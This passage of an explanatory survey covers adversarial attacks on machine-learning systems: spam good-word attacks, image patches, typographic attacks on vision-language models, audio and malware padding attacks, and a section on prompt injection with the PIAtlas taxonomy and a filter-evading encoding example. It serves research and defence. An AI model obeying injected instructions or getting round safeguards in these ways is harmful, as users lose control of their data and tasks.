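Spammers learned early on to add words that are typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which computes

log odds of spam = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

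and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate email lowers the total, just as "cruel" and "dismal" lowered the film review's score. The other filter, a maximum-entropy model, also adds up weights but learns them differently. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
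|---|---|---|
| From public word counts, without testing the filter | 112 | 149 |
| By testing, keeping the first good words found | 59 | 20 |
| By testing, keeping the best words | 29 | 9 |

Finding the best words took more than 60,000 test messages, and finding the first good ones took about 3,000 to 4,000. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could test it could beat it more easily because it relied heavily on a few words. The word that counted most toward classifying a message as legitimate supplied 63% of the weight needed to get spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because so many spammers were already doing it.

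Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found. Padding spam with the first good words made the naive Bayes filter block 63% less of it, and the other filter blocked almost none. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This protection lasts only until spammers find new good words, so the filter's owner has to retrain faster than spammers can find them.

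### A sticker that outweighs the rest of the picture

An adversarial patch is a small, clearly visible image that makes a classifier output a chosen label wherever the patch appears. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard network, labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

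To make a patch p, they solved

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the chosen label, and E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. A rotates and resizes the patch according to t, then pastes it into picture x at location l. At each step, the search pastes the current patch into a variety of pictures and adjusts the patch's pixels to make "toaster" more likely on average, so the patch can't depend on any particular background or position. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced averaging over transformations because ordinary altered images stopped fooling classifiers when the viewpoint changed. The universal triggers for text, published two years after the patch, use the same kind of average.

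A patch that has to work in any picture, and on a network the attacker has not seen, must be much larger than a change made for one picture and one known network. In the second case, changing a single pixel in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels is often enough to cause some error. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 pictures, placing the patch at random positions. When they tried a printed patch on a phone app that they had not used in training, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the view.

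"Adversarial Patch" attributes the patches' effect to the way image classification works. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a network learns to pick out the most prominent object. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. In support of this explanation, a picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked far less well than the patches.

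A patch can look harmless. Brown and colleagues made one resemble a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. They also point out that many systems process images that nobody looks at. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches for testing other classifiers, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

### Written labels

An attacker can mislead a classifier with a handwritten label, without using a computer to design a patch. CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, converts a picture and each candidate label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. It also learned to recognise written words, and these can outweigh the object they appear on. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) introduced the name "typographic attacks" for attacks that exploit this. One unit in CLIP responded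 both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The accompanying paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), shows a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects. They placed a sticky note beside each object with an unrelated handwritten word on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. For comparison, they made a copy of each photograph that differed only in having the word covered with the note's own colour. The models had to choose between the object and the written word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

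| Model | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large OpenAI version) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

CLIP followed the word about two-thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use this version of CLIP to process pictures, so the larger one's advantage probably comes from its language model. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average.

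Newer models do much worse when the picture itself contains less evidence for the answer. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether images were real photographs or AI-made, and added one line of text or a logo at the top of each image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that this reversed.

| Addition | GPT-5.4, real to "fake" | GPT-5.4, fake to "real" | Claude Sonnet 5, real to "fake" | Claude Sonnet 5, fake to "real" |
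|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| A label such as "REAL" | 32.9 | 45.2 | 61.0 | 37.2 |
| An order such as "Answer: REAL" | 32.5 | 57.8 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| A file path containing the label | 79.5 | 17.4 | 97.4 | 13.8 |
| A Getty Images or Gemini logo | 41.4 | 46.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 |

Without any added text, GPT-5.4 recognised only 49% of the AI-made images and Claude Sonnet 5 only 42%, so the text did not have to override a reliable judgement. Some of the reversals are also more understandable than calling an apple an iPod, because a file path or an agency's logo often does indicate where an image came from and might mislead a person too.

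Neither greater accuracy nor reasoning protected the models in this task. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models was the most accurate on average, but orders to answer "fake" changed its answer on 97.5% of the real images it had classified correctly, compared with 74.4% for the smallest. In models that could answer with or without reasoning, reasoning made the attacks more effective in 42 of 48 comparisons. Some models cited the added text as evidence in their reasoning.

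The meaning of misleading text in a picture matters more than its appearance. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) found that such text cut the average accuracy of two small models from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing the text or replacing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Replacement text had little effect on the answer if it was unrelated to the question, even when it suited the picture. The paper's defence therefore replaces suspect text with two different unrelated words, one at a time, and changes the model's answer only if both edited pictures produce the same new answer. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the attacks had caused and made at most about 1% of the correct answers wrong.

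A misread label can also make a robot fetch the wrong object. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a robot in simulated homes containing stickers that named the object it had to fetch. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong thing. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view. These results are weak evidence of how often real robots would fail. The researchers selected the 59 trials from 1,199 because they could attribute any failure in them to the stickers, and they had added CLIP to a robot whose original detector does not respond to writing.

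### A sound that ends the transcript

Whisper, the speech recogniser that invents words for noise, can also fail in the opposite way. It stops transcribing when it produces a special end marker. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for one short sound s that would make Whisper produce this marker first, whatever speech followed:

maximise over s the product of P(first output = end marker | s + xⱼ) over all training recordings xⱼ

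The "+" means the sound comes before the recording and does not overlap it. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 numbers at Whisper's sampling rate. It probably sounds like static, and a cap on each number keeps it quieter than typical speech.

The attack used a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings. A random sound in the same place had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, where Whisper still left out many words but changed few of the others. The sounds also worked at least 92% of the time on three other collections of speech. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English. The smallest multilingual model still returned nothing for at least 94% of recordings, but the medium-sized one returned nothing for only 10% to 51%, depending on the language.

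The attack needs white-box access, and a sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to work on another. Someone could use the attack to hide hate speech from automatic moderation, or to stop others from transcribing private recordings. It exploits the same score that Borodin and colleagues raised to stop Whisper from inventing words.

### A voice over a video

Newer models answer questions about video and sound, so an attacker can mislead them with ordinary speech. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtracks of videos. On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions, the voice repeated "The answer is" followed by a wrong option. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the spoken option rose from 9.5% to 43.4%. For Gemini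 3.1 Pro, that share rose less, from 10.0% to 32.2%. Writing the same false answer on the screen misled both models more often, with matching shares of 56.7% for Flash and 41.0% for Pro.

The voice had much less effect in a test where models named what a video showed. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy was 97% without the voice and less than one percentage point lower with it. This fits the pattern in the image tests, where added text worked best when the models were unsure. But the spoken phrase was also milder in this test, naming an object without calling it the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

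A model has to recognise speech to be misled by it. The voice hardly changed the answers of PandaGPT, an older model, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor speech recognition. CLIP's weakness to misleading text likewise depends on its ability to recognise written words.

### Bytes that the computer ignores

Malware detectors decide whether a program file is harmful. Windows ignores any bytes after the last section of a program file, so adding some there doesn't change what the program does. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose these bytes to fool MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs directly from their bytes. The attack easily meets the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, because the padded program is as harmful as the original.

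MalConv examines up to 2 megabytes of a file. It fills shorter files with a padding symbol and cuts off longer ones, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains. Bytes added to a short file therefore replace padding, while bytes added after the cut-off have no effect. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) traced MalConv's decisions to the parts of the file that influenced them. The network gave weight to locations known to be useless for detecting malware, and changing a few bytes was enough to evade it with high probability.

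In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and tested them against attacks that ranged from changing a few bytes to injecting several megabytes. Most of the deep networks did well only on programs from the same period as their training data. Detectors based on features chosen by experts, such as the system functions a program uses, performed better against the attacks and on newer programs. Added bytes can change some of these features, such as byte statistics, but leave many others unchanged.

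Commercial antivirus products usually combine several checks. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first looks for known byte patterns, then applies a learned model to the file, and finally runs the program in isolation to observe its behaviour. Padding cannot disguise that behaviour, but running a program takes several seconds, so the system skips this step when the learned model is confident enough. An attacker who makes the file look clearly harmless to the model can avoid the strongest check. In the paper's tests, attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively, and skipping more checks to save computing time made it less robust.

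### Does the original stay intact?

The additions differ in how much of the original they leave in place.

| Addition | Why it works | Effect on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Good words in an email | Outweigh the other words | None |
| Patch in a picture | Outweighs the other objects | Hides what is underneath |
| Written label | Counts as evidence about the picture | Hides what is underneath, often only background |
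| Voice over a video | Counts as evidence about the video | May drown out quieter sounds |
| Sound before speech | Triggers the rule for ending a transcript | None |
| Bytes after a program | Fill space that only the detector examines | None |

The patch lay beside the banana in the photograph of the table, so the example was concatenative in the strict sense. In the tests that placed the patch at random, it could land on the main object. If it hid the object completely, the original label would no longer be correct, but "toaster" would still be wrong.

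Covering part of an image can cause errors by itself. The two random words in the test with AI-made images help to measure this. They reversed only 4% to 9% of the correct answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, so most of the effect on these models came from what the text said. But they made Ivy-xDetector, a model built to detect AI-made images, accept 21% of the fakes it had caught without them. When the text was an order to answer "real", it accepted 77%. On a second collection of images, the figures were 4% with the random words and 34% with the order.

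The voice in the video test probably caused some errors by drowning out other sounds. On questions about what could be heard, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 10.7 points of accuracy but gave the answer the voice suggested in only 6.7% of cases. The remaining errors were other wrong answers, as one would expect if the original sound had become harder to hear.

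## Does the altered kind cover the most common settings?

Most research on adversarial examples concerns the altered kind, which covers the most common settings in experiments on image classifiers. Documented attacks on working systems, however, mostly involve large, obvious changes or added content, and rarely involve small perturbations.

The clearest count for research is in the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples*, where 20 of the 22 attacks in the table modify a known input and two generate a new one. But the survey covers only object recognition and concentrates on examples that resemble real objects. It mentions images that people cannot recognise, but its table omits the evolutionary search that Nguyen and colleagues used to make them. A count that included speech and text would probably give the altered kind a smaller majority.

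Research on defences follows the same pattern. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with the same "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a random sample and may change it by at most ε. In *The Attack Generator* (2019), Assion, Schlicht and colleagues even write that every adversarial attack contains some measure of imperceptibility, although anyone nearby can hear a hidden voice command. *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) still uses the narrow definition and tests the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent on MNIST digits.

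### Content that has to get through

An attacker usually has particular content to get past a model, such as a spammer's advertisement, a malware author's working program or a pirate's film. This is one reason to start from an existing sample.

The change does not have to be small. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, while an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The viewers want to see the match, so they will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or footage of a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. Adding a border produces a concatenative example, because the match stays intact inside it. Refilming a screen preserves the content, as an altered example does, but it can change almost every pixel by far more than usual perturbation budgets allow.

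Spammers have even more freedom, because they can design a new advertisement from scratch to get past the filter rather than keep to a particular original. Attackers who have content to deliver can sometimes use the obfuscated kind too. A hidden voice command, for example, carries a definite message, but only the machine has to understand it.

### A known answer and a measurable change

An original sample also supplies the correct answer for the example made from it, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. This works for a slightly changed picture and also for a paragraph with an added sentence, once somebody has checked that the sentence does not contradict the answer. Label propagation therefore sets both altered and concatenative examples apart from most obfuscated ones, but its only advantage for altered examples over concatenative ones is that they do not need that check.

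The altered kind has a clearer advantage in measurement. Researchers can compare two defences directly if both are tested with a budget of 8/255, but there is no unit for how misleading a sentence is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe resistance to such bounded changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. A model that fails even this narrow test is not robust, so the test is useful whether or not real attackers keep to the budget.

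The ℓp distance between two pictures does not reliably match how different they look to a person. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps every black and white pixel. This is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, but a person sees the same stripes. Gilmer and colleagues show pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, some of which look nearly identical to it and others obviously different. They also point out that computing a model's exact robustness within a budget is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

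According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the bounded problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would also help with other problems. Ease of evaluation is a good reason to study small changes, but it doesn't show that attackers use them.

### Can every example count as an altered one?

The broadest argument for the altered kind is that the other two kinds are special cases of it. Any two pictures of the same size differ by some perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows every pixel to take any value, so a photograph of a panda can become static, a gibbon or a blank rectangle. On this view, a fooling image is a large alteration of a photograph, and a distractor is an alteration of a paragraph by insertion.

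With so large a budget, however, every picture would count as "altered", and the term would be uninformative. The term is informative because the original's correct label must still be correct after the change. Static made from a photograph of a panda fails this condition because "panda" is no longer the right label.

Concatenative examples do meet the condition, and some are small changes by edit distance, the usual measure for text. Adding a ten-word distractor to a 120-word paragraph gives an edit distance of ten words, or about 8% of the paragraph, which is not much more than the share of words that TextFooler changed in its longer film reviews. One could therefore merge altered and concatenative examples into a broader kind, samples that someone has modified without changing the correct answer. This broader kind covers many common settings, including the pirated boxing match.

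But the broader kind doesn't require a limit on the size of the change, so it loses the measurable limit that made altered examples convenient to study. It also groups examples that work differently, since TextFooler replaces the evidence in a review and AddSent adds a competing answer. Anyone who defends the altered kind has to choose between a narrow category that is easy to measure and a broad one that covers more of what attackers do.

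### When does a change have to be invisible?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case of each of their five rules for what an attacker may submit.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given sample, changed in a way nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given sample, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
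| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds real to people | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

They found many cases in which a less noticeable change would help an attacker, for example because the attack would take longer to discover. But none of the attacks depended on the change being less noticeable. An attacker who could not make an invisible change could make a visible one or start from a different sample.

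They then examined the cases that often motivate papers on small perturbations. The most common is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another case is a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment once a teller compared the picture with the transaction, so ordinary forgery might work better. In a third, a driver alters a number plate to avoid traffic fines. A misread plate may only lead a person to look at the photograph, whereas a spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs stops that person from reading it too.

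In each of these cases, either nobody inspects the input, so a visible change would work, or somebody checks the result, so fooling only the model is not enough. An invisible change is most useful when a person would notice a visible change to the input but does not check the model's answer.

An attacker may also not need small perturbations, because classifiers already make mistakes on ordinary samples. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified samples until the model gets one wrong. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of ordinary samples, the attacker has a better than even chance of finding an error within 14 tries.

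Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The errors that the fast gradient sign method finds make up a tiny share of all possible inputs, but an attacker can produce them at will. This matters most to an attacker with particular content to deliver, such as a pirate who needs the filter to miss one boxing match and gains nothing if it misjudges some other video.

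Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, and newer systems may provide the missing case. Chen and colleagues' altered meeting recordings from 2026 come close, because a user might listen to a recording before asking an assistant to summarise it. But the change only has to sound innocent, as an echo does.

### What do real attackers do?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, in the narrow sense, or from the use of gradients.

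They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 or so samples, which experts had to check. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, instead report 4,600 uncertain samples for the same study, of which 100 were adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and had not optimised anything. These changes start from an original and keep it convincing to the victim, so they support the idea that attackers modify existing content, but not the idea that they keep to a small perturbation budget.

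The most efficient method by researchers' measures may not be the most efficient for an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Research papers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, which leaves out people's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

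Attackers also have to get past the rest of the system around the learned model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The first layers blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. Because the system did not respond at once, a spammer could not easily tell which change had affected the result.

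The largest real case in the NIST taxonomy concerns ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, one man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service in a $2.5 million fraud. Showing a clear photograph of another person is a common form of deception, but it fits none of the three kinds because the photograph is an ordinary, readable picture with nothing added.

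Other "real-world" cases are weaker evidence. Vassilev and colleagues also list successful attacks on malware detectors and an email filter, but researchers ran these as demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many such cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives several reasons why a case may overstate the risk. In some, academics attacked a system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

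The evidence had not changed much by May 2026, at least for programs that look for intruders on computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. Intruders cannot see the model's parameters, and these programs are not meant to answer outsiders' queries.

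Incident databases may, however, miss attacks that nobody can notice, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove what attackers do. Altered examples are also possible without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try changes at random and keep the best one, much as a gradient-based search does. So although small perturbations are common in research, nobody has shown that they are common in practice.

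According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns inputs that fool a finished model, which includes all three kinds. The people who run machine-learning systems seem to worry more about model theft and about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

### Added content that gives orders

In applications built on language models, added content can act as an instruction as well as mislead the model. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. It should follow the instructions and treat the documents only as information. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text that the model wrongly treats as an authoritative instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an order to send private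 files to a stranger.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish two ways to deliver such text. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or other material that the model will read. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types it into the request. They separate both from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A jailbreak does not need to override a developer's or user's instructions, although one attack can both jailbreak a model and override such instructions.

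An indirect injection has nearly the same form as Jia and Liang's attack. The user's request and the other documents stay intact, and the right response is still the one the user asked for. The example is therefore concatenative even if the attacker wrote the whole email, because the original sample is everything else the model receives. A distractor offers a wrong answer to the user's question, while an injected instruction is meant to replace the question. Direct injection fits the concatenative kind less neatly, because the only original part of the input is the developer's instructions.

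Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as

maximise, over all texts t of a given length, Pr[ J(R, O) = true ]

where O is what the attacker wants, R is the model's response after the attacker has added t, and J is a judge that decides whether R achieves O. The probability is needed because a model can answer the same input in different ways. The formula contains no original text that t has to resemble and no perturbation budget. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

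There is better evidence that people attempt prompt injection than that they use small perturbations. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that the number of malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models in every edition of its list from 2023 to 2026. However, OWASP's ranking does not count attacks, and an injection on a web page may never fool a model.

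It is also unclear what share of attacks on AI are prompt injections. The NIST taxonomy lists adversarial examples under predictive systems, such as classifiers, and prompt injection under generative ones. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most industrial applications were still predictive. So prompt injection may be the leading concern for language models but not the most common attack on AI overall.

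### How PIAtlas divides prompt injections

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, sorts injections by how the attacker constructed the text, not by what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model or how the attacker found it. Its six classes are based on which part of a text an attacker can change while making the same request. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

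The researchers collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them. The model's class labels agreed closely with one researcher's on a sample of 300. The table compares texts from 13 benchmarks, texts from a contest in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant, and 13 incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026. One text can belong to several classes.

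| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks (%) | Contest (%) | Incidents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99 | 99 | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 35 | 76 | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 5 | 69 | 1 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29 | 67 | 2 |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation the model is in | 14 | 4 | 2 |
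| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8 | 12 | 2 |

Instruction manipulation appears almost everywhere because even a plain command counts as one. Obfuscation varied the most between settings, being rare in benchmarks and incidents but common in the contest. Contestants had a reason to disguise their text because they faced filters and could try again. But only about 2% of the distinct entries in this contest and one other succeeded, so the contest column mostly shows what people tried.

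The incidents are few, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that they are skewed towards systems connected to other tools. Some are working exploits that the vendors confirmed, which does not show that criminals used them. Many depended on how the text was delivered, such as by putting it where a program would read it but a person would not see it. PIAtlas does not include these delivery methods in its classes.

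It also leaves out changes to images or sounds that contain no readable instruction, such as the altered recordings by Chen and colleagues. These recordings make a model act against the user's wishes, as other injections do, but they are altered examples because of how they are made. Prompt injection describes an attacker's effect on a model, so it can overlap with more than one of the three kinds.

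### Problems without a budget

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made attacks harder to define and defences harder to evaluate. An image classifier is either right or wrong about a cat, but whether a long reply is harmful depends on context and opinion, and non-experts find it hard to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it makes mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. A defence that uses the same judge to block harmful replies will get a perfect score by definition.

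It is also hard to define which inputs are acceptable. If any input that produces harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence, although this reveals no new weakness. Similarly, the translation program was counted as failing when it correctly translated a sentence about a dog. For small perturbations, the perturbation budget rules out most such cases automatically.

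Automatic search is also less effective on language models than on image classifiers. Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers reliably beat any designed by hand, but Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

Some researchers see the difficulty as a sign of progress, because the field now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones. Others think preventing one type of behaviour may be simpler than making a classifier right about every class. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can define it precisely, but for scientific understanding they recommend small, formal problems like the bounded one. On their view, altered examples remain useful in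 research regardless of how often attackers make them.

### Border cases

The three tests place most examples easily, but some inputs give mixed results.

| Case | Is there an original sample? | Can a person read the result? | Is the original content intact? | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a normal question | Yes | The question, but not the addition | Yes | Concatenative |
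| Perturbation added to silence | Yes, but an empty one | No, there are no words to hear | There is none to preserve | Altered if inaudible, obfuscated if heard as noise |
| Sticker covering part of an object | Yes | Yes | Partly | Concatenative if the object is still recognisable |
| Encoded text that a model can read but a filter cannot | Yes, the plain text | Usually not without decoding | In meaning, but not in form | Altered for the filter, obfuscated for a human reader |

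The gibberish alone is obfuscated, but the whole input is concatenative because the question stays readable and complete. The irrelevant prompts made of digits and consonants were of this type. PIAtlas classifies only the added text, so it usually labels such a string as obfuscation.

Whether a perturbation of silence counts as an altered example can depend on how its size is measured. Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation's loudness relative to the original recording. Perfect silence has an amplitude of zero, so by that measure every perturbation is infinitely loud. An ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each number in the waveform, can still be applied. The correct transcript is empty before and after the change, so a perturbation too quiet to hear counts as an altered example. If it is loud enough to hear as noise, a listener cannot tell whether the attacker started from silence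 or built the sound from nothing.

A sticker that covers 5% of a picture is a small change under ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, but may be the largest possible change under ℓ∞. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a well-known experiment with stickers on stop signs follows the standard rules only if the limit on changes is measured in ℓ0. Treating the sticker as added content avoids having to choose a distance, but someone must then judge whether enough of the object remains.

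When encoded text gets past a filter, the filter makes the mistake, because it would have blocked the same message in plain form. The language model behind it may read the message correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a forbidden word drawn with typed characters got past a chatbot's safeguards. People can read such a drawing at a glance, so it counts as altered in meaning-preserving form, even though it looks nothing like the typed word. Most people could not read a message in cipher, so for them it would be obfuscated. Classifying such an input therefore requires saying which program made the mistake and who was supposed to be able to read the input.

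## Does a defence against one kind work against the others?

A defence against one kind mostly does not work against the others. Training a model against small perturbations also protects it from some small perturbations of other types, but this gives little reason to expect resistance to stickers, static or added sentences. Such training can even make the model ignore changes that matter.

### Training on the worst case

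The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues' version solves

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside them is ordinary training. In practice, each training step first runs projected gradient descent on a batch of pictures to find harmful perturbations, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The inner search adds a lot of computation, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

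The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test samples a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table gives some of the highest published results, all for ℓ∞ budgets.

| Pictures | Budget | Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
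|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Vision transformer with a billion parameters | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, the leaderboard's most robust | 78.8 | 62.1 |

In 2018, the highest robust accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at this budget was 47%. Much of the progress since then has come from more training data. The first model in the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Under a weaker attack than AutoAttack, a smaller version reached 57% robust accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 74% when an image generator supplied 90% of the training images. The billion-parameter model learned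 from more than a billion captioned images.

Models with this resistance are less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary models classify 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the robust models averaged 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 18 points lower on ImageNet. The gap is partly because the robust models often use weaker network designs. When the same design also had an accuracy figure for ordinary training, the average gap was about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100.

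### Defences that only hid the gradient

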